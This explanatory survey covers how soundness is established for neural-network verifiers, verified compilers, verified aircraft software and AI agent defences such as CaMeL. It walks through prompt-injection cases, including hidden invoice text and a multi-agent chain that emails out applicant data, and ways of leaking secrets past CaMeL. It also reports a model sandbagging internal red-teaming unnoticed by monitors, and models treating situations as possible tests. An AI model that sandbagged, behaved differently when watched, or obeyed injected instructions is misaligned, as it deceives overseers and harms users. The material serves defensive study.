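Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test neural network verifiers against planted counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong labels at chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere. They then attacked each network with thousands of search steps from 1,000 starting points and with a standard collection of other attacks, and kept only the planted points that none of these attacks found. A verifier is wrong if it certifies a region containing any of the 206 remaining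 counterexamples.

Of the tools tested, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou produced false claims. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 vision-transformer problems. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false claims, but the 2024 version did not support vision transformers.

The only fault that anyone traced was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, and it had nothing to do with rounding. Some layers slide a window over an image and average the values inside it. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The library's developers fixed this after receiving the test cases. Because the two verifiers shared the library, agreement between them was no evidence that either was right. The cause of Marabou's fault remains unknown, though its developers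 suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi.

### Counting wrong verdicts

The competition shows more broadly how often verifiers are wrong. A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that, because of rounding errors, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the same main-track answers twice. The seven tools had 62 wrong verdicts in total when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when it could miss by up to one millionth. On one set of image problems, the tool NNV came first under the exact rule and last under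 the tolerant one, where it had 19 wrong verdicts.

The result under the exact rule depends on how one particular computer rounds, while the tolerant rule can penalise a correct proof, because a property may hold for every input and still come within a millionth of failing. Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026, in which a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points but cannot count against another tool's proof.

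Under this rule, eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track gave a total of 1,135 wrong verdicts. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them. The other 12 tools gave 180 wrong verdicts and 24,126 correct ones, or about one error in 135 verdicts. The 2026 problems included a new version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. α,β-CROWN won the competition, and its only penalty in the main track was on this benchmark.

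These totals may overcount or undercount false proofs. They include reports of violations without a valid counterexample, which are not false proofs. They also leave out some false proofs, because a false proof counted as correct unless another tool found a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, like those that proof assistants already produce.

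### Certificates that depend on random samples

Randomized smoothing also adds sampling error. Its certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), depends on p, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the winning label. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program labels many noisy copies and uses a Clopper-Pearson interval to find a lower limit for p. It has to choose the winning label from a separate sample, for the same reason that privacy auditors choose their attack on separate runs.

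If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the lower bound on p rises to 0.99993 and the radius to about 1.91. A hundred times as much computation thus increases the radius by only about half.

Each of these certificates still has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being false, so as many as ten false ones among 10,000 would be consistent with the method's guarantee. A counterexample for one image therefore disproves that image's certificate but not the method. Counterexamples for thirty of the 10,000 images would be strong evidence of a fault.

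It is also difficult to show that an attack has broken an image's certificate, because the label after the attack also comes from a vote among random copies. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce Jin and colleagues' rounding attack on smoothing. One possible reason is that their attack used the most common label in a sample without calculating the confidence in that label. An attacker who tries many slightly different images may eventually get a wrong label from an unlucky sample, even if the certificate is true.

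Rounding can invalidate the guarantee that randomized smoothing provides. The proof assumes that adding Gaussian noise to two nearby images produces overlapping ranges of results. On a computer, the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal which image it came from, and a network can react to those digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* gives a constructed example with a certified radius of 1.26 where an input 0.8 away has a different label.

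### Noise with gaps

Ilya Mironov had found the same kind of leak in differential privacy ten years earlier, in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012). The leak affects programs that add Laplace noise, as in the hospital patient count example.

Suppose a very crude noise generator can produce only −1.5, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.5. If the true count is 100, the hospital can publish 98.5, 99.3, 100, 100.7 or 101.5. If the count is 101, it can publish 99.5, 100.3, 101, 101.7 or 102.5. The two lists have no number in common, so anyone who sees 100.7 knows that the count is 100. This output has a positive probability under one dataset and zero probability under the other, so no value of ε satisfies the definition when δ is zero.

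Real generators can produce far more values, but still not all of them. The textbook method picks a random fraction from a finite set and takes its logarithm, which leaves gaps between the possible results. These gaps fall in different places when the noise is added to 100 than when it is added to 101. Mironov showed that an attacker can use the gaps to break the privacy guarantee with a few queries. All four general-purpose differential privacy systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable.

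The mathematical proof was correct, and a graph of the published counts would have looked normal. An audit that only checked whether each count was above some threshold would have had almost no power to detect this fault, because finding it required examining the last digits.

Mironov's solution limits the noisy result to a fixed range and rounds it to a coarser grid, chosen so that neighbouring datasets can produce the same values. This makes the published number slightly less accurate and ε slightly larger, but it preserves the guarantee.

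### Remedies and their costs

Neural-network verifiers need other remedies. The simplest is a safety margin, such as proving robustness for changes up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved that the numerical error is smaller than the margin. An attacker who designs the network may also be able to enlarge the error.

Outward rounding gives a proof. The verifier stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 then becomes the range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the range from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer of 1 and the 0 that ordinary rounding gives. Likewise, rounding a safe radius of two thirds down to 0.666 keeps it safe.

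Outward rounding makes the verifier do more work for each operation. The ranges also grow as it proceeds through the network, so it certifies fewer images. Outward rounding guarantees the deployed result only if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network. If the verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, its range contains only 1 and misses the 0 that another order produces.

Jia and Rinard also consider exact arithmetic with fractions. An exact solver would probably be too slow for a neural network, and the steps that prepare the problem for it would also have to be exact. The result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they found no deep-learning library that supports this.

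Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the dependence on order by storing every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, if the total is not too large to store. Jia and Rinard describe a variant that works on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.001, and every computer's error is below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest thousandth gives the correct result on all of them. The drawback is a coarser network, and when they wrote in 2020, researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust. Smoothing is easier to repair, since *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* proposes a sound method that runs about as fast as the unsound one.

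The most direct remedy is to verify the network as it will run. Developers fix the processor, the library, the precision, the batch size and the order of every sum, and the verifier follows the same steps with outward rounding. They may have to give up faster methods such as Winograd, and any change to these settings requires a new proof. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover every order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is computationally intractable in general, and they prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result.

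Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers at least state which implementations their results cover. A user could then check whether their system is covered, and a tester could rerun the images with the smallest certified leads on the same hardware.

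## Attacking verified systems on purpose

Researchers found many of the known faults in verified systems by chance. A planned attack is informative even if it fails, because there is a record of who attacked, for how long and with what access. Planned attacks on a verified compiler and on aircraft rebuilt around a verified kernel found very little wrong with the verified parts.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

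CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the processor instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

The testers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that end by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. The testers compile the same program with several compilers, run the results, and compare checksums. If two compilers give 5821 and a third gives 907, the third is probably wrong, and the testers don't need to know the right answer in advance. But the C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined and lets the compiler choose the effect of another 52. Two correct compilers could therefore disagree, so Csmith has to generate programs with only one possible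 meaning.

In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had faults too. Six were in its front end, which processes the source code before the proved part runs. One of them made CompCert treat −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory by putting −44,432 in a 16-bit instruction field, which can't hold a number below −32,768. The model omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers, which it did.

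The main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end. The researchers then found no mistranslations in the version under development in early 2011, despite spending about six years of processor time on CompCert. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster, but CompCert had none there.

CompCert's proof is a more likely explanation for its better results than its having fewer chances to go wrong because it does less rewriting. Csmith found 11 bugs that made GCC and LLVM produce wrong code even with optimisation switched off.

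Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the test could not find bugs in how CompCert handled them. Comparing compilers would also miss a mistake that every compiler made, though Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. The comparison does test CompCert's specification, because the other compilers do not use its formal description of C. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, wrote in a later blog post that confidence in CompCert depends on that description being right.

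A test like this becomes less informative as developers fix what it finds. LLVM 2.6 mistranslated about one random program in 400, but LLVM 2.8 mistranslated about two in a million. In 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith programs through LLVM overnight without finding a fault, so by then passing Csmith no longer distinguished a verified compiler from a well-debugged one.

### Two aircraft, before and after

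DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. Its air team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional attackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to documentation and source code.

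The red team took over the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

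The developers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and that it discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. In the second phase, they partitioned the computer that communicates with the ground and used the verified kernel seL4 to keep the partitions apart. One partition ran ordinary Linux and the camera software, which nobody had verified.

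The red team received full administrator control of that partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. On a conventional quadcopter, this would have been enough to take over the aircraft. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration in which hackers got in through the camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the aircraft back to their own base. On the rebuilt quadcopter, the camera partition could send messages to the component that held the keys but could not access its memory.

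| Target | Attackers' access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Documents and source code | Six weeks | Hijacked in flight |
| Original helicopter | Documents and source code | Six weeks | Broken into within an hour |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, first phase | Documents and source code, attacks by radio only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both rebuilt aircraft, second phase | The same, plus control of the camera partition | Six weeks | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
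| Rebuilt helicopter, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | One flight | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |

In August 2021, DARPA also invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacker convention, to attack the quadcopter. Air Force Magazine reports that nobody succeeded, but doesn't say how many people tried. The quadcopter was unable to fly, as safety rules required.

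The six-week searches are much better evidence than the demonstration flights. In the flights, the attackers used a few prepared attacks, some of which had worked on the old software. A system can resist those and still be vulnerable to new ones. During a search, the red team could study the new software and design attacks for it.

### What the helicopter test left out

The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme focused on remote attacks because a remote attacker can target many vehicles at once. Cofer and colleagues also excluded radio jamming, which no software can prevent, and attackers who steal an authorised user's identity. The test could not reveal such weaknesses, however long it lasted.

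DARPA's claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera partition is too strong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take. The link between the proofs and the security of the whole aircraft was also informal. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified too.

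These gaps made the exercise more useful, because an attack on seL4's proved code was unlikely to succeed, but a configuration error could have connected two partitions that should have been separate. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists finding missed assumptions and interface problems as one purpose of the test. The red team's failure is therefore evidence about parts of the system that the proofs did not cover.

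It is harder to say how much the proofs themselves contributed. Boeing had designed the original helicopter for safety, not security, and the quadcopter's maker probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control it. Adding authentication and separate partitions would have made both much harder to attack even without proofs. To isolate the effect of verification, a red team would have to spend another six weeks attacking the same design with an unverified kernel.

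In its final report, the red team found the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack", which implies that some forms worked or remained possible. It identified no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the final verified components. The published accounts come from DARPA, the programme's managers and the developers, and describe few of the attacks that failed. DARPA says the exercises exposed weaknesses for the developers to fix, but does not list them.

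### A red team that watches the work

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a faster version of this arrangement. In May 2026, the agency offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which will use AI to build and verify security software, and one red team to attack the results. Suggested targets include a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers.

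Each cycle lasts eight weeks. The blue teams build and prove for six weeks while the red team watches, and then the red team attacks for one week. The blue teams spend the last week studying the red team's report and choosing their next target. The report must describe the attempted attacks and their outcomes, with enough material for others to reproduce any that succeeded. No organisation can serve as both a blue team and the red team.

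ARIA wants a red team that looks beyond ordinary programming errors to gaps in specifications, assumptions about trusted code, and mistakes in installing a system or connecting it to others. It does not want penetration-testing firms with no real involvement in formal methods. This is sensible, given where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

The agency's case for proofs covers only attacks that exploit the behaviour of code over a network or other data connection. It excludes phishing, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. The agency estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, so even perfect software would leave most of the total cost in place.

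Projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and end by late November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. In early December 2026, ARIA still promised on the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The page included no attack results.

### Is one week enough?

A simple model gives a sense of what a week of attack can reveal. Suppose that a fault would take the whole red team T weeks to find on average, and that the team is equally likely to find it at any moment. The probability of finding it within t weeks is then

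1 − e^(−t/T).

If T is six weeks, the team has a 63 percent chance of finding the fault in a six-week exercise but a 15 percent chance in one week. ARIA expects its red team to handle three to five blue teams at once. If the red team divides one week equally among five systems, its chance of finding a given fault falls to about 3 percent. A criminal group that searched as effectively but had no deadline would have a 50 percent chance of finding the fault after about four weeks, and would almost certainly find it within a year.

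Preparation should improve these odds. The red team can study each design for six weeks and arrive with attacks ready, although the code may change until the last day. A week is enough to find shallow faults, such as a build tool that accepts false theorems or a missing check on file size, but it is probably too short to find a subtle mistake like the one in OCB2's proof.

Repeated cycles reveal more about a method of building software than about any one system. If every system in the programme contained a fault that took six weeks to find on average, eight weeks of attack would have a 74 percent chance of exposing at least one. Finding none would be moderate evidence that the teams' methods rarely leave such faults. But a customer who uses only the system from the third cycle still relies on what the red team could do to it in that week.

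### Attackers with AI

AI could make a week of searching for faults much more productive. ARIA cites two cases involving Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a fault that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In the model above, searching ten times faster raises the chance of finding a fault within one week from 15 to 81 percent, if the fault would otherwise take six weeks to find on average.

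This helps only if the search includes the faulty premise. Fuzzing for crashes, as in the lean-zip campaign, will rarely reveal a gap in a specification, however fast it runs.

Real attackers get faster tools too, so a passed test goes out of date. If a red team fails to break a system with this year's models, that is little evidence that the system would withstand an attacker with next year's. Developers can repeat the attack whenever a better model appears, which costs much less than hiring people for another six weeks. A proof does not go out of date as tools improve, although its premises may turn out to be false.

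AI can also undermine a red team's independence. ARIA requires both sides to use AI heavily, and if separate organisations use the same model, the attackers may share the builders' misunderstandings. Using a different model for the attack would reduce this risk.

A model may also hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

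### Measuring how good the attackers are

When a red team finds nothing, either the system is sound or the attackers were not good enough. The second explanation is somewhat less likely for HACMS, because the same kind of exercise had succeeded against the original vehicles. But the faults in those vehicles were easy to find, so that success doesn't show that the team could find difficult ones.

Developers can measure how well a red team finds faults by planting some, as SoundnessBench does for neural-network verifiers. Suppose they hide ten realistic faults in copies of a system, such as a weakened specification or a wrong setting in the kernel's configuration, and the red team finds eight. They can then be 95 percent confident that the team's chance of finding a fault of that kind is at least 49 percent. The test would also expose an AI attacker that makes little effort, provided it can't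 tell which faults are planted. The result doesn't apply to kinds of fault that the developers didn't plant.

The red team could also attack an ordinary program with the same purpose for comparison. If it spends a week on a verified SSH server, it could spend another week on an established unverified one. Finding several serious faults in the unverified server and none in the verified one would be much better evidence than testing only the verified server and finding none.

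If attackers fail despite having full access, their failure is stronger evidence for the guarantee, because missing source code can't explain it. A published list of assumptions also lets them start with the most doubtful ones. But people who watch a system being built for six weeks may come to share its builders' assumptions, as the partners on Ariane 5 did. Some members of the red team could therefore follow the work while others first see the system in the week of the attack.

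### Which attacks get published

Suppose researchers attack 100 verified systems and break ten. They publish all ten successes, because a broken proof makes a good paper, but only ten of the 90 unsuccessful attacks. Half of the published attacks succeeded, although only one in ten of all the attacks did. A long list of failures in verified systems is therefore good evidence of where such systems fail, but poor evidence of how often they do.

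Funders and vendors have the opposite incentive. DARPA had more reason to publicise a helicopter that resisted attack than one that did not. It had also chosen promising technology, since the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to its decision to fund the programme. The results may therefore not apply to a verified system built by a less experienced team.

Bug counts can mislead too, because they depend on how long people search. Yang and colleagues tested each commercial compiler only until they had found and reported a few crashes and a few mistranslations. They concentrated on GCC and LLVM, partly because the developers of those compilers responded to reports and fixed bugs. The counts therefore don't show which compiler was most reliable. Their CompCert result is more useful because they stated how much processor time they spent and which C features their test programs left out.

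ARIA's schedule could prevent much of this selection because the red team must report after every cycle, whether or not it breaks anything. The agency wants these reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record. However, its open-publication rule lists only specifications and proofs, so outsiders may never see the reports on failed attacks.

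## What should count as evidence for guarantees about advanced AI

ARIA's builders and attackers work on ordinary software, but the agency launched the programme in 2024 with the larger aim of putting powerful AI systems to work under mathematical safety guarantees. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had set out the approach with sixteen co-authors under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

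### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may either prove that violations never happen in the model or put an upper limit on their probability.

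Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir, and the specification is that the water never rises above 10 m. In the world model, rain can raise the level by at most 20 cm an hour, and the floodgates take two hours to open. The water can rise 40 cm before the gates take effect, so the verifier approves a plan only if the gates start to open by the time the level reaches 9.6 m.

The verifier checks each plan the AI system proposes and blocks any plan it can't certify, so verification doesn't require understanding the system itself. ARIA called this kind of verifier a gatekeeper.

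Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how trustworthy they are. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

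### The argument that testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find dangerous behaviour, which developers can fix, but they object that passing a test provides no rigorous guarantee. A red team can miss a serious fault, and a malicious developer could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

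They also doubt that test results carry over to later use. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence supports that rate with only 63 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the 3/n bound gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles. Both figures assume that the roads stay the same, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them. Recent AI models often treat a situation as a possible test, so their behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

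Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade. They attribute the improvement to better theory. But engineers could check that theory against thousands of real bridges, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

### Two critics and a reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough in symbols. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a verification tool on its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

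Some advocates want DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof that they cannot make anything harmful. Dickson thinks predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require data about its starting state, and researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of one brain.

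A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the proposal includes narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably refuses to make certain pathogens. This kind of guarantee is much easier to prove, because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list, but it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, and he likes formal verification. But he thinks that with a proof relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still do the hard part of showing that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spend the time listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't arise.

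*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both critics. It concedes that every guarantee concerns a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. The reservoir model, for instance, gives only an upper limit on rainfall, and the guarantee holds if that limit is right. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

The reply applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body.

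The reply adds a runtime monitor and a simpler backup system in case the model is wrong. With a backup, the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. For the reservoir, it could check every hour that the backup would still have time to open the gates after the next hour.

The reply also limits the approach to systems such as power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

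### Validating a model where it matters

Both sides therefore agree that a guarantee is no more reliable than its world model, but they disagree about whether anyone can get good evidence for that model in the situations where an error would be dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps only if someone tests those beliefs. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, and the FAA had approved the analysis. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated harmful plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But a plan needs accurate predictions only about the events it relies on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm.

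They do give a formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose rain exceeds the limit in one hour out of 10,000. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only about 42 percent. If rain exceeds the limit in one hour out of a million, that chance rises to 99 percent. But confirming that rate by observation alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years at one reservoir. Engineers can get stronger evidence by combining records from many reservoirs with physical limits on how much water the air can hold.

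An AI system can influence some of the things that a model has to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations. For example, a system that gives financial advice to millions of people changes how they behave. A planner also searches for plans that do well in the model, so it may find the rare plans that look safe only because the model is wrong. Random testing can miss these plans, just as it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for.

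The virus proposal has this problem too. Suppose researchers test their model of protein pairs on 300 pairs known to let viruses into cells, and it detects them all. They can then be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of pairs of that kind. But someone designing a virus to get past the check would look for a different kind of pair. The specification is also too narrow because, as Dickson notes, someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell's DNA without a virus that can enter the cell by itself.

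World models are easiest to trust for engineered systems with known physical limits, where the AI system can't make the exceptional cases more common, and hardest to trust where the AI system deals with people who react to it or where an adversary chooses the inputs.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA had earmarked £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of its gatekeeper, but in November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the process of selecting one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to develop.

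In May 2026, ARIA published a revised plan that moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA's second reason for the change was that timely international agreement now seemed less likely, so it decided to focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

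The new focus avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world, because people design software and can describe it precisely, though neither reason for the change concerned that difficulty. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Until it does, the programme will provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could keep a powerful AI system safe in the physical world.

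ARIA expects AI to do more and more of the proving, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions. The compression library lean-zip is already an example of this.

### What developers can prove today

The most direct guarantee would be a proof about the AI model itself. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds said that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Verifiers work better on small image classifiers, although they still leave some images undecided. Those proofs also concern a much simpler property than harmlessness, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice.

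Developers can instead try to restrict what a model does. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their review of 38 studies that no system gives a formal guarantee that an agent will carry out a whole task safely. Programs that check each action before it happens are the most mature approach, but their guarantees cover single steps or short sequences.

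Checking single steps can fail to keep a whole task safe. In one study, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and warn that the finding rests on a single study. When they repeated their literature search in September 2026, they found ten relevant earlier studies that the original search had missed.

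### What CaMeL guarantees

A narrower guarantee concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. CaMeL, a 2025 design, is meant to prevent such text from determining the agent's actions. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one language model writes a short program based only on the user's request and other trusted information. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply policies before each tool call.

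Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the landlord the amount on an invoice. The program reads the invoice, uses the second model to extract the amount, and pays the landlord. Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a payment to someone else, but it could make the second model return the wrong amount, and then only a suitable policy would stop the payment. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the program does what the user meant.

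CaMeL's developers have not proved that its tracking of data is sound. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways around this tracking. In one, a program first records that a customer is rich, then corrects this if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the correction never runs, so CaMeL never marks the record as secret. A later step can then send an email that reveals it.

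Another leak comes from ordinary Python code outside the interpreter, which tries again when a policy blocks the program. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Twenty yes-or-no answers would reveal any balance below £1 million to the nearest pound.

### How CaMeL did in tests

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as other designs, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Garby and colleagues reran its banking tasks with two newer language models:

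| CaMeL setup | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks, and they had few successful attacks left to stop.

Old attacks can also stop working as models improve. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a sample of existing test cases succeeded against any setup, even an agent with no defence, so these cases could not show whether a defence worked. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defence, 2.5 percent with CaMeL and 7.5 percent with another defence, PromptArmor. But CaMeL completed only 27.5 percent of tasks, while PromptArmor completed 90 percent. All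 these figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests there were 40 cases. If so, only one attack succeeded against CaMeL, a result compatible with a true rate as high as 11 percent.

CaMeL also needs a model that can write working programs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and the programs they wrote failed to run in up to 68 percent of attempts. Some other defences use the agent's model to write the security policy, which is another case of a machine-written specification. The policies written for one of these defences, Progent, let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

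A group of agents may be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to read a database and another to send messages. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user, so it sent the email.

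Each agent's guarantee held, but it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That was false for the messaging agent, whose "user" was another program passing on untrusted text. Average results would hardly have revealed the problem, because attacks on the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, compared with 12.9 percent without CaMeL. When they changed the agents to send instructions and untrusted data separately, no attack succeeded.

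### What impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics sets limits on any such guarantee. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how hard a string of bits is to describe by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million zeros, which a short program can print.

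Hasan considers records of what an AI system saw and did. He proves that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can prove that any particular record both obeys a policy and has complexity above n. If one could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first such proof and print its record. The program would need little more than the number n, which takes only about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. The record would then have a short description, which contradicts the proof that its complexity is above n.

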